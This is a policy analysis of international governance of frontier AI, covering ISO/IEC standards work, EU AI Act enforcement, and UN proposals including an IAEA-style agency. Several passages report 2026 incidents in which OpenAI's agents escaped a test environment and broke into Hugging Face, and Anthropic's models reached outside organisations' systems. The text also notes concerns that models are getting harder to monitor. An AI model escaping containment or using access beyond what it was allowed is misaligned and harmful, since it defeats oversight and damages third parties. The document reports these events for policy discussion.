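The ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, also writes standards, but its members are states. If the US government left the ITU, the United States would lose its membership there, but ANSI would keep its seat in ISO. Even if the government left every treaty organisation that discusses AI, American companies would still have a say in SC 42 through ANSI, which has one vote, the same as Rwanda's standards body.

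Unlike ANSI, some ISO members are government agencies, including China's. ANSI also draws on the US government's expertise. If the government told its specialists to stop taking part, ANSI would keep its vote but lose advice from people who have tested unreleased models.

A national body can leave a committee at any time. If a participating member fails to vote, ISO or IEC sends a reminder, and the member becomes an observer unless it replies satisfactorily within four weeks. It can ask to become a participating member again after a year. As an observer it can still vote on enquiry and final drafts, so a country that stops participating in SC 42 loses much less than one that leaves a treaty.

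American companies have reasons to prefer ISO and IEC to the ITU. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes* cites criticism that the ITU's procedures are not rigorous enough and let through poor or politically motivated proposals, which led some major US companies to drop out. Roberts and Ziosi found that the ITU's AI standards mostly concern AI use in telecommunications networks. A government with few technology companies might still prefer the ITU, because its own officials can speak there.

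### Who does the work

Some countries have more influence over the text than others, even though their votes are equal. In November 2024 JTC 1 listed 17 posts for running SC 42 and its working groups, including some that partner committees filled. Seven went to people from European countries, three each to people from the United States and Japan, and one each to people from Canada, China, Australia and South Africa. China led one of the five main working groups. Nobody from Latin America, or from any African country except South Africa, held a post.

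IDM reports that more than 35 national bodies and 250 experts attended the April 2026 meeting in Singapore, including delegates from the United States and China. But Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said that richer countries sent far larger delegations and spoke more, while members from poorer countries often abstained. The voting rule excludes abstentions from the count, so the result depends more on the countries that can afford to follow the work.

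The same imbalance exists between companies and everyone else. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to work on standards 80 hours a week, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Another estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process. Some interviewees also said that multinational companies place experts on several countries' national committees. If so, one company can influence several votes, and an American company could still influence votes through the British or German committee even if ANSI left.

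ISO and IEC publish very little about who proposes and writes each standard, so it is hard to tell how much of the drafting is done by companies. Their involvement also varies, and interviewees described OpenAI and several other developers of advanced AI as largely absent. The companies that know the most about frontier models may therefore have less influence in SC 42 than established technology companies.

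Organisations without a national seat can join as *liaisons*, which can comment but not vote. ISO lists 26 liaisons in the category that can also propose new standards, including the ITU, the European Commission, Consumers International and MLCommons, an engineering consortium that builds AI benchmarks. The list does not include the Network of government testing bodies or the Frontier Model Forum, an association of frontier developers. To join this category, an organisation must be a legal entity with members and statutes, a requirement that could be difficult for a coalition such as the Network to meet.

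Broader participation slows the work of setting standards. Some of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said many newcomers could not attend consistently, so others took their place and reopened questions the group had nearly settled.

### What is ready for a standard

Roberts and Ziosi interviewed 50 experts on AI standards, mainly about fairness in large language models. They conclude that bodies such as ISO should concentrate on "trailing-edge" problems, where practice is better established, and avoid the "leading edge" of AI. They think ISO can write standards for how a company manages risk, and faster organisations should write the detailed methods for testing the newest models.

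Roberts and Ziosi argue that AI developers have less reason to write or adopt common safety standards than railway companies have to agree on a gauge. Trains need a common gauge to run on other companies' tracks, whereas AI developers mostly don't need common safety standards to make their products work. Roberts and Ziosi found that adoption of international AI standards was low, although companies including Anthropic had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001. For the same reason, they don't want industry groups to replace ISO altogether. Newer organisations displaced ISO in setting internet standards, but companies already wanted those standards because they connected networks. Safety standards need outside pressure, and governments already know how to use ISO standards in regulation.

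Standards committees are used to settling disagreements on technical grounds, but a disagreement about values, such as what is fair, doesn't always have a technical answer. One interviewee said that a standard based on an American rule of thumb for fair selection rates would be illegal to apply in Britain.

Governments may find it harder to agree on standards for fairness than for weapons. Roberts and Ziosi do not claim that their case represents every AI issue, and governments with different equality laws can still agree that a model should not help a novice make a pathogen. But they would have to agree on how much help is too much, which also involves a judgement about acceptable risk. The science of measuring such help is less settled than that of measuring bias in a hiring system.

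The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US agency that houses CAISI, was more optimistic about standardising testing in its 2024 plan. According to *The Role of AI Safety Institutes*, NIST considered shared testing practices, terminology and incident response plans both urgent and ready for standardisation, but thought that methods for interpreting a model's inner workings needed more research first. The disagreement with Roberts and Ziosi is partly about how detailed a standard should be. A standard could require evaluators to record whether a model's filters were on without specifying the questions they ask.

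*The Role of AI Safety Institutes* proposes drawing on the expertise of the government institutes that test frontier models. It compares three groups that could write standards. The institutes of the United States' allies could move fast and have strong expertise, but other countries might reject their work as the product of a club of rich countries. A group built around the United States and China would be slower and somewhat more legitimate. SC 42 would be the most legitimate, but also the slowest and the least expert. These ratings are judgements rather than measurements. The paper suggests using all three groups for different kinds of standard, and the allied institutes could later submit their work to SC 42.

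Within SC 42 the institutes could only advise, because each country has only one seat. Most of them would also need a wider mandate and more staff. A year later, Roberts and Ziosi still found the links between the institutes and standards bodies weak. Singapore is one government that has proposed a method for testing generative AI to SC 42, but the project was still at an early stage two months after Singapore hosted the meeting.

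### Faster routes

ISO and IEC have shorter procedures of their own. A *Technical Specification* is for subjects that are still developing. Once participating members approve the proposal, they need only one more vote, which lasts eight weeks and requires a two-thirds majority. The red-teaming project, which ISO/IEC registered in April 2025, takes this route. DIN's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a project page from the German standards body, still listed it as an early work item in August 2026. Drafting was slow during those 16 months and no compulsory vote delayed the project, so cutting ballots would not have helped.

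A committee can avoid most of the drafting for a *Publicly Available Specification* by adopting a document that an outside organisation has already published. The chair can start the eight-week vote, and approval needs only a simple majority of participating members. In principle, a test method from MLCommons could become an ISO/IEC document within a few months. It would expire after six years unless the committee converted it into another type of document. Roberts and Ziosi warn that the lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to get their own preferences adopted.

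NIST can publish without an international vote. It released its AI Risk Management Framework in 2023, and its "zero drafts" project prepares early texts, with comments from a wide range of people, before a standards body starts work. This should help with slow drafting in particular. In 2026 CAISI also had an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which covered systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Agents may be a more promising subject than safety in general because they have to work with other companies' software, and that alone could make developers want common standards, as it did for railway companies.

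Industry groups are even faster. The Frontier Model Forum publishes technical reports and guidance that can serve much the same purpose as a formal standard, and MLCommons publishes benchmarks for performance and safety. These groups work closely with the developers who know the models best. A national standards body in Brazil or Egypt can vote in SC 42 but not on what the Frontier Model Forum publishes. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees also complained of having too many such documents to choose from, and companies can pick the ones that suit them.

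### Can slow standards govern fast-changing models?

The strongest evidence against the ISO process is how long it has taken to define generative AI. ChatGPT came out in late 2022. In October 2023, ISO/IEC registered an amendment to add generative AI to their terminology standard. They closed the enquiry vote in November 2025 but had not published the amendment by May 2026. ISO/IEC list March 2027 as the publication date for the European version, more than four years after ChatGPT came out. A related amendment to their standard on machine-learning systems has the same date. Roberts and Ziosi would leave basic work such as terminology to ISO, so their division of labour does not remove the delay.

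Defenders of the process reply that a standard for how a company works can last much longer than a test. A rule that someone outside the development team must assess each model before release would make sense for many generations of models, but a fixed set of questions, such as the chemistry benchmark DualChem, will no longer distinguish between models once most of them score close to 100%. Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees thought a certificate for a language model could also lose its value soon after it was issued, because developers keep changing the model. They thought it might be better to certify the organisation.

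The reply is right about how quickly standards age, but a company can meet a process standard by following its risk procedures correctly and still release a dangerous model. A foreign government that wants to know whether the model helps novices make weapons needs test results and evidence that the test was good.

Roberts and Ziosi propose that ISO write the general standard and that bodies such as MLCommons or the government institutes supply the tests and keep them current. This would probably work better than asking SC 42 to write the tests, but it would move important decisions away from the countries that vote in ISO, because whoever updates a test can change which models pass. National bodies could keep some control by voting on each new version in an eight-week ballot. However, evaluators have to keep many of the questions about dangerous capabilities secret, so dozens of national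 bodies could not review them.

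## What can a regional body do on its own?

The European Union can make developers follow its rules, at least if they want European customers, whereas ISO can publish a standard but cannot enforce it. The EU's AI Act is binding law in all 27 member states, and on 2 August 2026 the European Commission, the EU's executive, gained the power to enforce the part that covers frontier models. The Commission's AI Office does this work. Europe has few frontier developers, so the Office deals mostly with American companies, and the US government dislikes this.

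### How the AI Act reaches foreign developers

The rules cover *general-purpose AI models*, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies can build into their products. A developer must follow the rules if it places such a model on the EU market, wherever it trained the model. The European Commission's *General FAQ* extends this to models inside other systems, and to some models that a company uses only internally, if that use is essential to a service for others or affects people's rights in the EU. Hogan Lovells' *The EU AI Act* (2024) notes that a developer based outside the EU must appoint a representative in Europe.

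Every developer of such a model must keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, exempts developers that publish their weights under an open licence from the first two duties, unless the model poses a *systemic risk*, the Act's term for the danger of large-scale harm from the most capable models.

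*Article 51* presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The run on 29,000 chips described earlier used 10²⁶ FLOP, ten times the threshold. The developer should notify the AI Office within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will, according to the recital that the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces. The developer can contest the presumption (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025).

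More efficient training can bring a dangerous model below the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, but the Commission can still designate the model if its capabilities or impact match those of models above the threshold. It can also change the threshold. A developer cannot avoid the rules by compressing a large model into a small one, because the Commission counts the original model's computation when it decides whether the small one is general-purpose. These powers help only with models the Commission knows about, and would not reveal an unreported training run.

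Developers of systemic-risk models have four further duties under *Article 55*, as the Future of Life Institute reproduces it. They must evaluate the model, including by attacking it to find weaknesses, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from cyberattack. The article does not specify what level of help with a biological weapon is unacceptable.

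### What the Commission can demand

The Act gives the Commission several powers over these developers. It has used only the mildest so far.

| Power | What the Commission can do | Reported use by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Information (Article 91) | Require documents and answers | Requests to more than 30 companies; further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| Evaluation (Article 92) | Test a model or appoint experts to test it | None; the Commission is building test environments |
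| Measures (Article 93) | Request safeguards, or have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | None |
| Fines (Article 101) | Charge up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The AI Office differs from UK AISI and CAISI most in its power to evaluate models, since both of those bodies depend on developers' goodwill. *Article 92* lets the Office test a model when the developer's documents are insufficient, or to investigate a systemic risk. The Commission's *Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets it ask for access to the weights, the source code and the computers that host the model, up to every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging of the evaluators' activity, which would help keep their test questions secret.

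If the Commission appoints outside experts, it must consider whether they share owners, staff or money with the developer, and whether they had a contract with any developer in the previous 12 months. Most people who understand frontier models well have such ties. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes the pool of qualified independent evaluators as very small.

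In an emergency, the Commission can keep a model off the market before it opens formal proceedings. To do so, it must make a preliminary finding that the developer broke the law, and there must be an urgent risk of serious damage. In ordinary proceedings, the developer has at least 21 days to answer the preliminary findings before the Commission can fine it.

The fines are large, but losing the market would usually cost more. Suppose a developer has a worldwide turnover of €20 billion, a fifth of it from Europe. The maximum fine would be €600 million, while a year off the European market would cost €4 billion in sales. Losing the market is a much weaker threat to a developer that publishes its weights and earns little in Europe. Article 93 allows the Commission to have a model recalled, but nobody can recall copies that users have already downloaded.

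### What the AI Office has done so far

The first serious test came from two incidents in the summer of 2026. OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic's models gained access to the systems of three outside organisations during security tests. Both companies told the Commission before telling the public, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*.

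The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Some went to developers of advanced models and covered security, outside evaluation and how they monitor models in use. Others went to more than 30 companies that had neither published a summary of their training content nor taken part in informal talks.

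Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reports from Euronews that OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. The Office asked for more in November. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) says the questions covered how many incidents there had been, where they affected the EU and what the companies had changed. The Commission also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

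Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* then reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only the requests for information.

The proceedings may fail on a point of law. The Act does not cover models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, as IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* explains. Lawyers whom Constantin cites think this exempts testing. Bloomberg's sources describe another reading, in which the escapes show that the companies failed to assess risks properly during internal research. Article 55 gives that reading some support, because it requires developers to assess risks, including those from a model's development. But this duty applies to developers of models that the Act covers,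 so the Commission would probably have an easier case over a model that went on the market than over one that never did.

The outcome matters well beyond these two companies. If the exemption covers testing, the EU has strong powers over a model once it is on sale but weak ones in the months before release, when an evaluator's findings could do the most good.

It is also unclear whether the Office could use its powers fully. Agence Europe reported that it had 140 staff before enforcement began, 40 of whom worked on AI safety. Christoph cites a recommendation from the think tank Pour Demain for at least 160 people on general-purpose models alone by 2030. The Commission has appointed a scientific panel of 60 independent experts to help, and etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the Commission is building secure environments where it can test models itself.

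Until those exist, the AI Office mostly reads what developers send it. This is better than reading a voluntary safety report, because a misleading answer can now lead to a fine, but it is still not much verification. Pour Demain, other civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers make the same complaint in an open letter that Uuk summarises. They point out that the most demanding duties rest on developers' own declarations, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check claims about computation and test results.

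### The Code of Practice

Article 55 is so general that developers need more detailed guidance. For now they have the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which 13 independent experts wrote and the Commission approved in August 2025. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security, but only the last is specifically about systemic risk.

A company that signs the safety and security chapter agrees to write a safety framework and apply it to each of its most capable models. It has to:

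- examine at least four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation;
- decide in advance what level of each risk it will accept, and by what measure;
- test the model and add safeguards until the risk is acceptable;
- use independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the company cannot find qualified ones;
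- send the AI Office a report on the model around the time of release;
- report serious incidents within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm.

Under the Code, each developer sets its own limit on acceptable risk, although it has to justify that limit to the AI Office. Two companies could therefore follow the Code correctly and reach different decisions about the same model. A foreign government can learn more from the Code about how a developer works than about how safe the model is.

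The European Commission lists 21 companies that signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. It called the other parts of the Act and the Code "profoundly detrimental to innovation", according to The Decoder's *Google agrees to sign the EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign. Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek had not signed as of January 2026, according to an online wiki article, *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

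A company that does not sign the Code must still show by other means that it meets the same duties under the Act. Christoph notes that it can expect more requests for information, and more detailed ones. The Commission trusts signatories more, and Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, also expected them to face smaller fines.

The Chinese companies' absence is a bigger gap than Meta's refusal. Several of them publish their weights, so Europeans can use the models without the developer running any service in Europe. The AI Office can write to DeepSeek and fine it, but would have trouble making DeepSeek pay or admit an evaluator to its offices.

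### European standards and why they are late

Developers may rely on the Code only until there is a *harmonised standard*, a European standard written at the Commission's request to support a law. CEN and CENELEC, the European counterparts of ISO and IEC, write these standards. As in ISO and IEC, the members are national standards bodies, but all of them are European, so the American body ANSI has no vote.

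A harmonised standard gives a developer more protection than the Code does. A developer that follows one gets a *presumption of conformity*: the authorities treat it as meeting the legal duties that the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Suppose a standard described how to measure the help that a model gives novices in a laboratory. A developer that ran the test as written could presume that it had met that part of its duty to evaluate. If the test were poor, the Commission would have to show that it was.

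Frontier developers do not seem to have such a standard yet. In December 2026, Mätzler still described their options as signing the Code or complying with its three chapters in another way.

CEN and CENELEC have been working mainly on standards for high-risk systems, such as AI that sorts job applications, rather than frontier AI. The Commission requested these standards in May 2023, and the two bodies missed the original deadline of April 2025, partly because they began before the EU had agreed on the Act's final text, which dates from June 2024. They also could not simply adopt ISO's work, because ISO/IEC 42001 covers how an organisation manages its AI, whereas the Act is meant to protect the health, safety and rights of people outside the organisation. And European standards need broad agreement among national bodies, much as ISO's do.

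The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, after the Commission proposed a delay because the standards were not ready, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports. The rules for frontier models still started on time, partly because a group of experts could finish a code much faster than CEN and CENELEC could finish a standard.

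### Do developers apply EU rules everywhere?

If companies followed EU rules everywhere, the EU would be protecting people far outside its borders. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, named this the *Brussels effect* in 2012. To sell in a large market, a company has to meet that market's rules. If making two versions of a product costs more than making one, the company sells the strict version everywhere. Foreign governments may also copy the rules, sometimes because their own companies already follow them.

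Whether this works for frontier AI probably depends on what the developer is required to do. A developer usually trains a model once and sells it in many countries. If it tests the model for biological risks or protects the weights from theft to comply with EU rules, customers in Brazil also benefit at no extra cost. But a developer can easily change labels, filters and release dates by country. A European order to withdraw a model would not stop its sale in Brazil.

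There is little evidence that any developer has changed its practice worldwide because of the Act, which is what a real Brussels effect in AI would require. The best evidence for one is that most of the big American developers signed the Code, including the commitments on testing and security. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had published safety frameworks before the Code existed, so they were already doing some of what they promised the Commission. At least 30 companies had not published a training summary, which suggests that many developers had not met even one of the easier duties in Europe, although models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

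Chatham House, a London research institute, argues for several reasons that the Brussels effect "has yet to materialize in AI". Critics say Europe has little at stake in the industry it regulates, since it has few frontier companies and makes few chips. Governments that might have copied the Act have instead turned away from binding rules, worked through other regional bodies or sought deals with the United States or China. Chatham House thinks investment now attracts governments more than comprehensive rules do, and it regards the Code as non-binding and open to geopolitical pressure.

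This argument is good on governments but weaker on companies, because a developer can apply European rules worldwide even if no other country copies them. Chatham House's point about the Code also needs qualifying, since the duties behind it are binding and the Commission can now enforce them. The legal version of the Brussels effect seems to have mostly failed so far, while the commercial version seems plausible for testing and security but unproven.

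### American pressure and the option of leaving Europe out

In 2025 the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign the Code, according to Bertuzzi. President Trump has also accused the EU of using its technology laws to target American firms. Formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could increase the tension, according to Bloomberg. Chatham House lists fear of an American backlash among the reasons the EU has moved from safety towards competitiveness.

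The pressure has not stopped enforcement altogether. etailment reports that in July 2026 the Commission fined Google a total of €890 million under a different law, the Digital Markets Act. The Commission also started enforcing the AI Act's frontier rules on schedule. Opening proceedings against the two companies would be better evidence of its independence than sending them questions.

A developer can also avoid the Act by not offering a model in Europe. Meta did something similar in 2024, when it kept its Llama models that handle images out of the EU, citing unpredictable regulation. Threatening to withhold a model works best when it is much better than its competitors, because European companies would be at a disadvantage without it, and less well when a rival is willing to serve those customers.

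A developer that withheld a model from the European market would mostly avoid the AI Office's inspections, but Europe would still be exposed to the model. OpenAI's agents did not need to be on sale in Europe to break into Hugging Face. A criminal elsewhere could use a withheld model against a European hospital, and the AI Office might have no right to examine it. AWP's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, has said a company that considers its system very dangerous should not put it on the market. Following that advice would protect European users from the product, but not from people who can use it elsewhere.

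The American government could also ask companies to keep new models from the AI Office, as it did with UK AISI. A company might then have to choose between displeasing its own government and paying a European fine.

The Commission doesn't treat the Act as sufficient. Virkkunen is pursuing global rules through the G7, the G20 and the UN because incidents such as the Hugging Face attack often cross borders, according to Uuk's summary of a Financial Times report.

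### Other regional bodies

No other regional body has comparable powers. The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 members that is separate from the EU, opened a treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. The EU, the United Kingdom and the United States signed it on the first day. Signing alone does not oblige a state to carry out the treaty. The treaty enters into force only after five ratifications, including at least three by Council members.

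The treaty commits states to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when public authorities use AI. For private companies, each state can either apply the treaty's duties or take other measures. Countries outside Europe can join the treaty, which they cannot do with the AI Act. But it has no compute threshold and no office that tests models, and even in full force it would not give anyone the right to demand access to GPT-6 Astra.

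The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) published a voluntary guide to AI governance in 2024. ASEAN works by consensus among its members and has no equivalent of the European Commission that could fine a company. The African Union adopted a continental AI strategy the same year, but its 55 member states are responsible for implementing it. Chatham House observes that many developing countries care more about access to computing power, data and AI infrastructure than about writing their own rules. A government in that position is unlikely to threaten to exclude a developer from its market.

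These governments could benefit from the EU's work if the AI Office shared what it learned. Christoph thinks regulators elsewhere could build on European findings that are useful and portable. But the Act's confidentiality rules protect trade secrets and other information developers hand over, so a regulator in Kenya or Indonesia may learn that a model is still on sale in Europe without learning the test results.

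## What could a universal body under the United Nations do?

Many proposals for governing frontier AI start with the UN because nearly every government already belongs to it. Each member has one vote in the General Assembly, so Kenya, which has no vote in the European Union, has the same vote there as the United States. As of early December 2026, the UN has a scientific panel on AI and an annual conference about it, but neither can set binding standards or inspect developers.

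### The scientific panel

The General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members come from all regions and serve in a personal capacity, not for their governments. They serve three-year terms, according to Trend's *OSN vytvorilo nový poradný orgán pre umelú inteligenciu*. The first co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines. The Panel's annual report and shorter briefs cover non-military AI and can inform policy but not prescribe it. UN staff support the Panel's work, but the UN does not review or approve its findings, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026).

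In its preliminary report of 1 July 2026, the Panel concluded that AI was developing faster than scientists could understand it or governments could adapt. It estimated that the complexity of the tasks AI can do was doubling every four to seven months, according to The Straits Times' *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*. At that rate, complexity would grow three- to eightfold between annual reports. The Panel also described an "evidence dilemma", quoted in The Citizen's *UN report highlights opportunities, risks and governance dilemmas of AI*. Governments want evidence before making a major decision, but by the time they have it, it may be too late to act.

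The Panel published its first brief on 21 September 2026, about two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. Researchers had long warned that three conditions together could lead to a loss of human control: an AI system with a goal its developers did not intend, the ability to pursue that goal, and an environment that allows it. Bengio said all three were present in the incident. The Panel did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is. It described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any.

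Two months is fast for an international body, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI depended on what others had already found. The Panel's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, wider research, and an investigation by METR, an organisation that tests AI agents. The Panel cannot demand a developer's records, so it would have had very little to write about if OpenAI and Hugging Face had disclosed nothing.

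### The Global Dialogue

The Global Dialogue on AI Governance first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, with more than 4,200 participants from nearly 170 states. UN Secretary-General António Guterres said 111 of the countries there had never taken part in talks on AI governance before, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*. The United Nations describes the Dialogue as a place to discuss cooperation and share good practice, so governments left Geneva without new obligations. They will meet again in New York in May 2027.

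*Dialogue as Governance* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) compared governments' official statements and found little agreement. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI governance to rest on human rights law, while the Group of 77 and China, a large bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Few statements addressed which forum should stop AI from becoming a threat to peace. The most consistent theme was access to the technology, and the article suggests this is where the Dialogue could deliver commitments. A future agency that only carried out inspections would therefore offer most of these governments little of what they came to Geneva to ask for.

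### Proposals for a stronger institution

On 21 September 2026 Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, and Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, launched a statement at the UN in New York. In the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the signatories make three demands:

1. Companies should test models before deployment and give qualified independent evaluators enough access to assess the risks.
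2. Governments and regional organisations should coordinate common standards, share reports of serious incidents, and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
3. UN member states should explore creating an international institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when AI crosses certain capability thresholds.

The third demand is the most ambitious, but it only commits governments to "explore" an institution. Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026) points out that the Call does not create an agency, define the thresholds or make testing compulsory anywhere. Governments would still have to negotiate all three.

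At launch, the Finnish list had leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Australia, Canada, Germany, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa and the United Arab Emirates, plus the president of the European Commission. A day later, Stanciuc (2026) counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. By late November the number had reached 32, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

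The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) reported that the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were missing at launch. Gill later gave a count without names, so France may have joined since. President Emmanuel Macron has promoted a separate Paris Call for AI Security, which 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed by 23 November. dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework* reports that Macron wants companies to accept its principles as a condition of access to markets. That would give the Paris Call an enforcement mechanism, which the Norwegian and Finnish call lacks.

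Scientists and politicians had asked for more a year earlier, in September 2025, when over 200 people, including Bengio and his fellow AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines. They wanted governments to agree by the end of 2026 on international bans on the most dangerous uses of AI, with independent audits and an international body to oversee them, according to Mezha's *Експерти закликали світові уряди визначити "червоні лінії" для використання штучного інтелекту*. A few weeks before that deadline, governments were not close to such an agreement.

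Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, suggested a UN framework convention on AI safeguards, similar to the UN's approach to climate change. He also thought the world might need an institution to set common technical standards, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026).

Guterres has chosen a milder option. At a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November, he asked governments to begin discussing a "multilateral AI Risk Management Framework". He wants it in place by next year, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*. The framework would cover coordinated testing, basic transparency and independent evaluation of frontier models. Gill describes it as a structure to help countries build their own safety systems, not a treaty or a regulation. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte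 der Menschheit“* found no evidence that Washington or Beijing had committed to it. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to carry it forward.

The General Assembly has taken up AI again since the Call, but not to build the institution that the signatories asked for. In November its Second Committee, which handles economic matters, approved a resolution drafted by Russia with Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. The vote was 79 to 57, with 42 abstentions, according to CNews' *Россия добилась принятия в ООН своей резолюции о развитии ИИ* (2026). The resolution opposes letting a few countries and companies monopolise AI and supports wider access for developing countries. The full Assembly was expected to consider it in December, according to Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026). Both accounts rely on a Russian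 diplomat, and neither mentions testing or verification.

The resolution will not bind any state, even if the full Assembly approves it. The vote is mainly useful as a sign of how divided governments have become, as the Assembly had created the Panel and the Dialogue by consensus only 15 months earlier. Some Western governments may have objected to the sponsors as much as to the text.

### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

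Støre compared the institution he has in mind to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), according to Anews. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) describes what an AI version might look like. It divides the IAEA's work into three tasks: writing standards for nuclear safeguards (checks that a state is not diverting nuclear material to weapons), monitoring and inspecting nuclear sites, and promoting peaceful nuclear technology.

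States have to agree to these checks. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, every member except the five recognised nuclear powers must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Each state signs an agreement with the IAEA, declares what material it has and where, then reports what comes in and goes out.

Inspectors visit the sites to compare the declarations with what is there. They count and weigh material, take samples, and leave seals and cameras behind. They also calculate the *material unaccounted for* (MUF) at a plant:

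MUF = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

If a plant starts the year with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 20 kg and ships 30 kg, it should have 90 kg left. If inspectors measure only 88 kg, 2 kg are unaccounted for. Measurement error might explain the gap, but the IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, and the same gap every year would add up to that much in four years.

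This accounting works only for material the inspectors know about. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside its declared sites, and inspectors uncovered it only after the 1991 Gulf War. In 1997 the IAEA approved an Additional Protocol that gives inspectors more information and short-notice access to more places. Each state has to accept the protocol separately.

If IAEA inspectors find a violation, the agency's director general reports it to the Board of Governors, which has 35 member states. The Board can tell the state to correct the problem and can cut off technical assistance. The agency's statute also requires the Board to report the violation to the UN Security Council. No country has a veto on the Board. In February 2006, for example, it voted 27 to 3, with five abstentions, to report Iran to the Council. That December the Council imposed sanctions, which any of its five permanent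 members could have vetoed.

### Does the comparison with nuclear material hold?

An AI agency would need something to count, and Belfield argues that chips would take the place of nuclear material because training depends on physical equipment. He is replying to critics of the nuclear comparison, who say that AI is software and has no equivalent of plutonium. Chips are easier to control in one respect, because fewer companies are involved in producing them. Belfield notes that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the nuclear goods under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

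Inspectors would learn much less from counting chips than they do from weighing plutonium, because the count does not show what the chips were used for. If someone copies the weights of a finished model, nothing goes missing from the building, so the equivalent of "material unaccounted for" (MUF) is zero. A compute threshold also goes out of date, whereas 8 kg of plutonium will be as dangerous in 2036 as it is today. Belfield concedes that his proposals would be much less compelling if algorithms improved significantly or developers could easily spread training over many sites.

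The biggest difference between nuclear and AI inspections is who would have to accept them. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty requires safeguards from countries without nuclear weapons. The five recognised nuclear powers accept inspections voluntarily, and only at some civilian sites. The United States and China most need inspecting in AI, and their position is closer to that of the nuclear powers. An agency that copied the nuclear arrangement exactly could inspect a data centre in Kenya, but could inspect OpenAI's only if the United States agreed.

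Belfield proposes using access to advanced chips to encourage countries to consent. His agency would certify that a country properly supervises its frontier developers, and countries without that certification could not import advanced chips. This would be a strong incentive for most of the world, but a much weaker one for the United States, whose companies design the leading chips, and for China to the extent that it can make its own. The United States would also have to enforce the export ban, so the scheme needs American support even for inspections in other countries.

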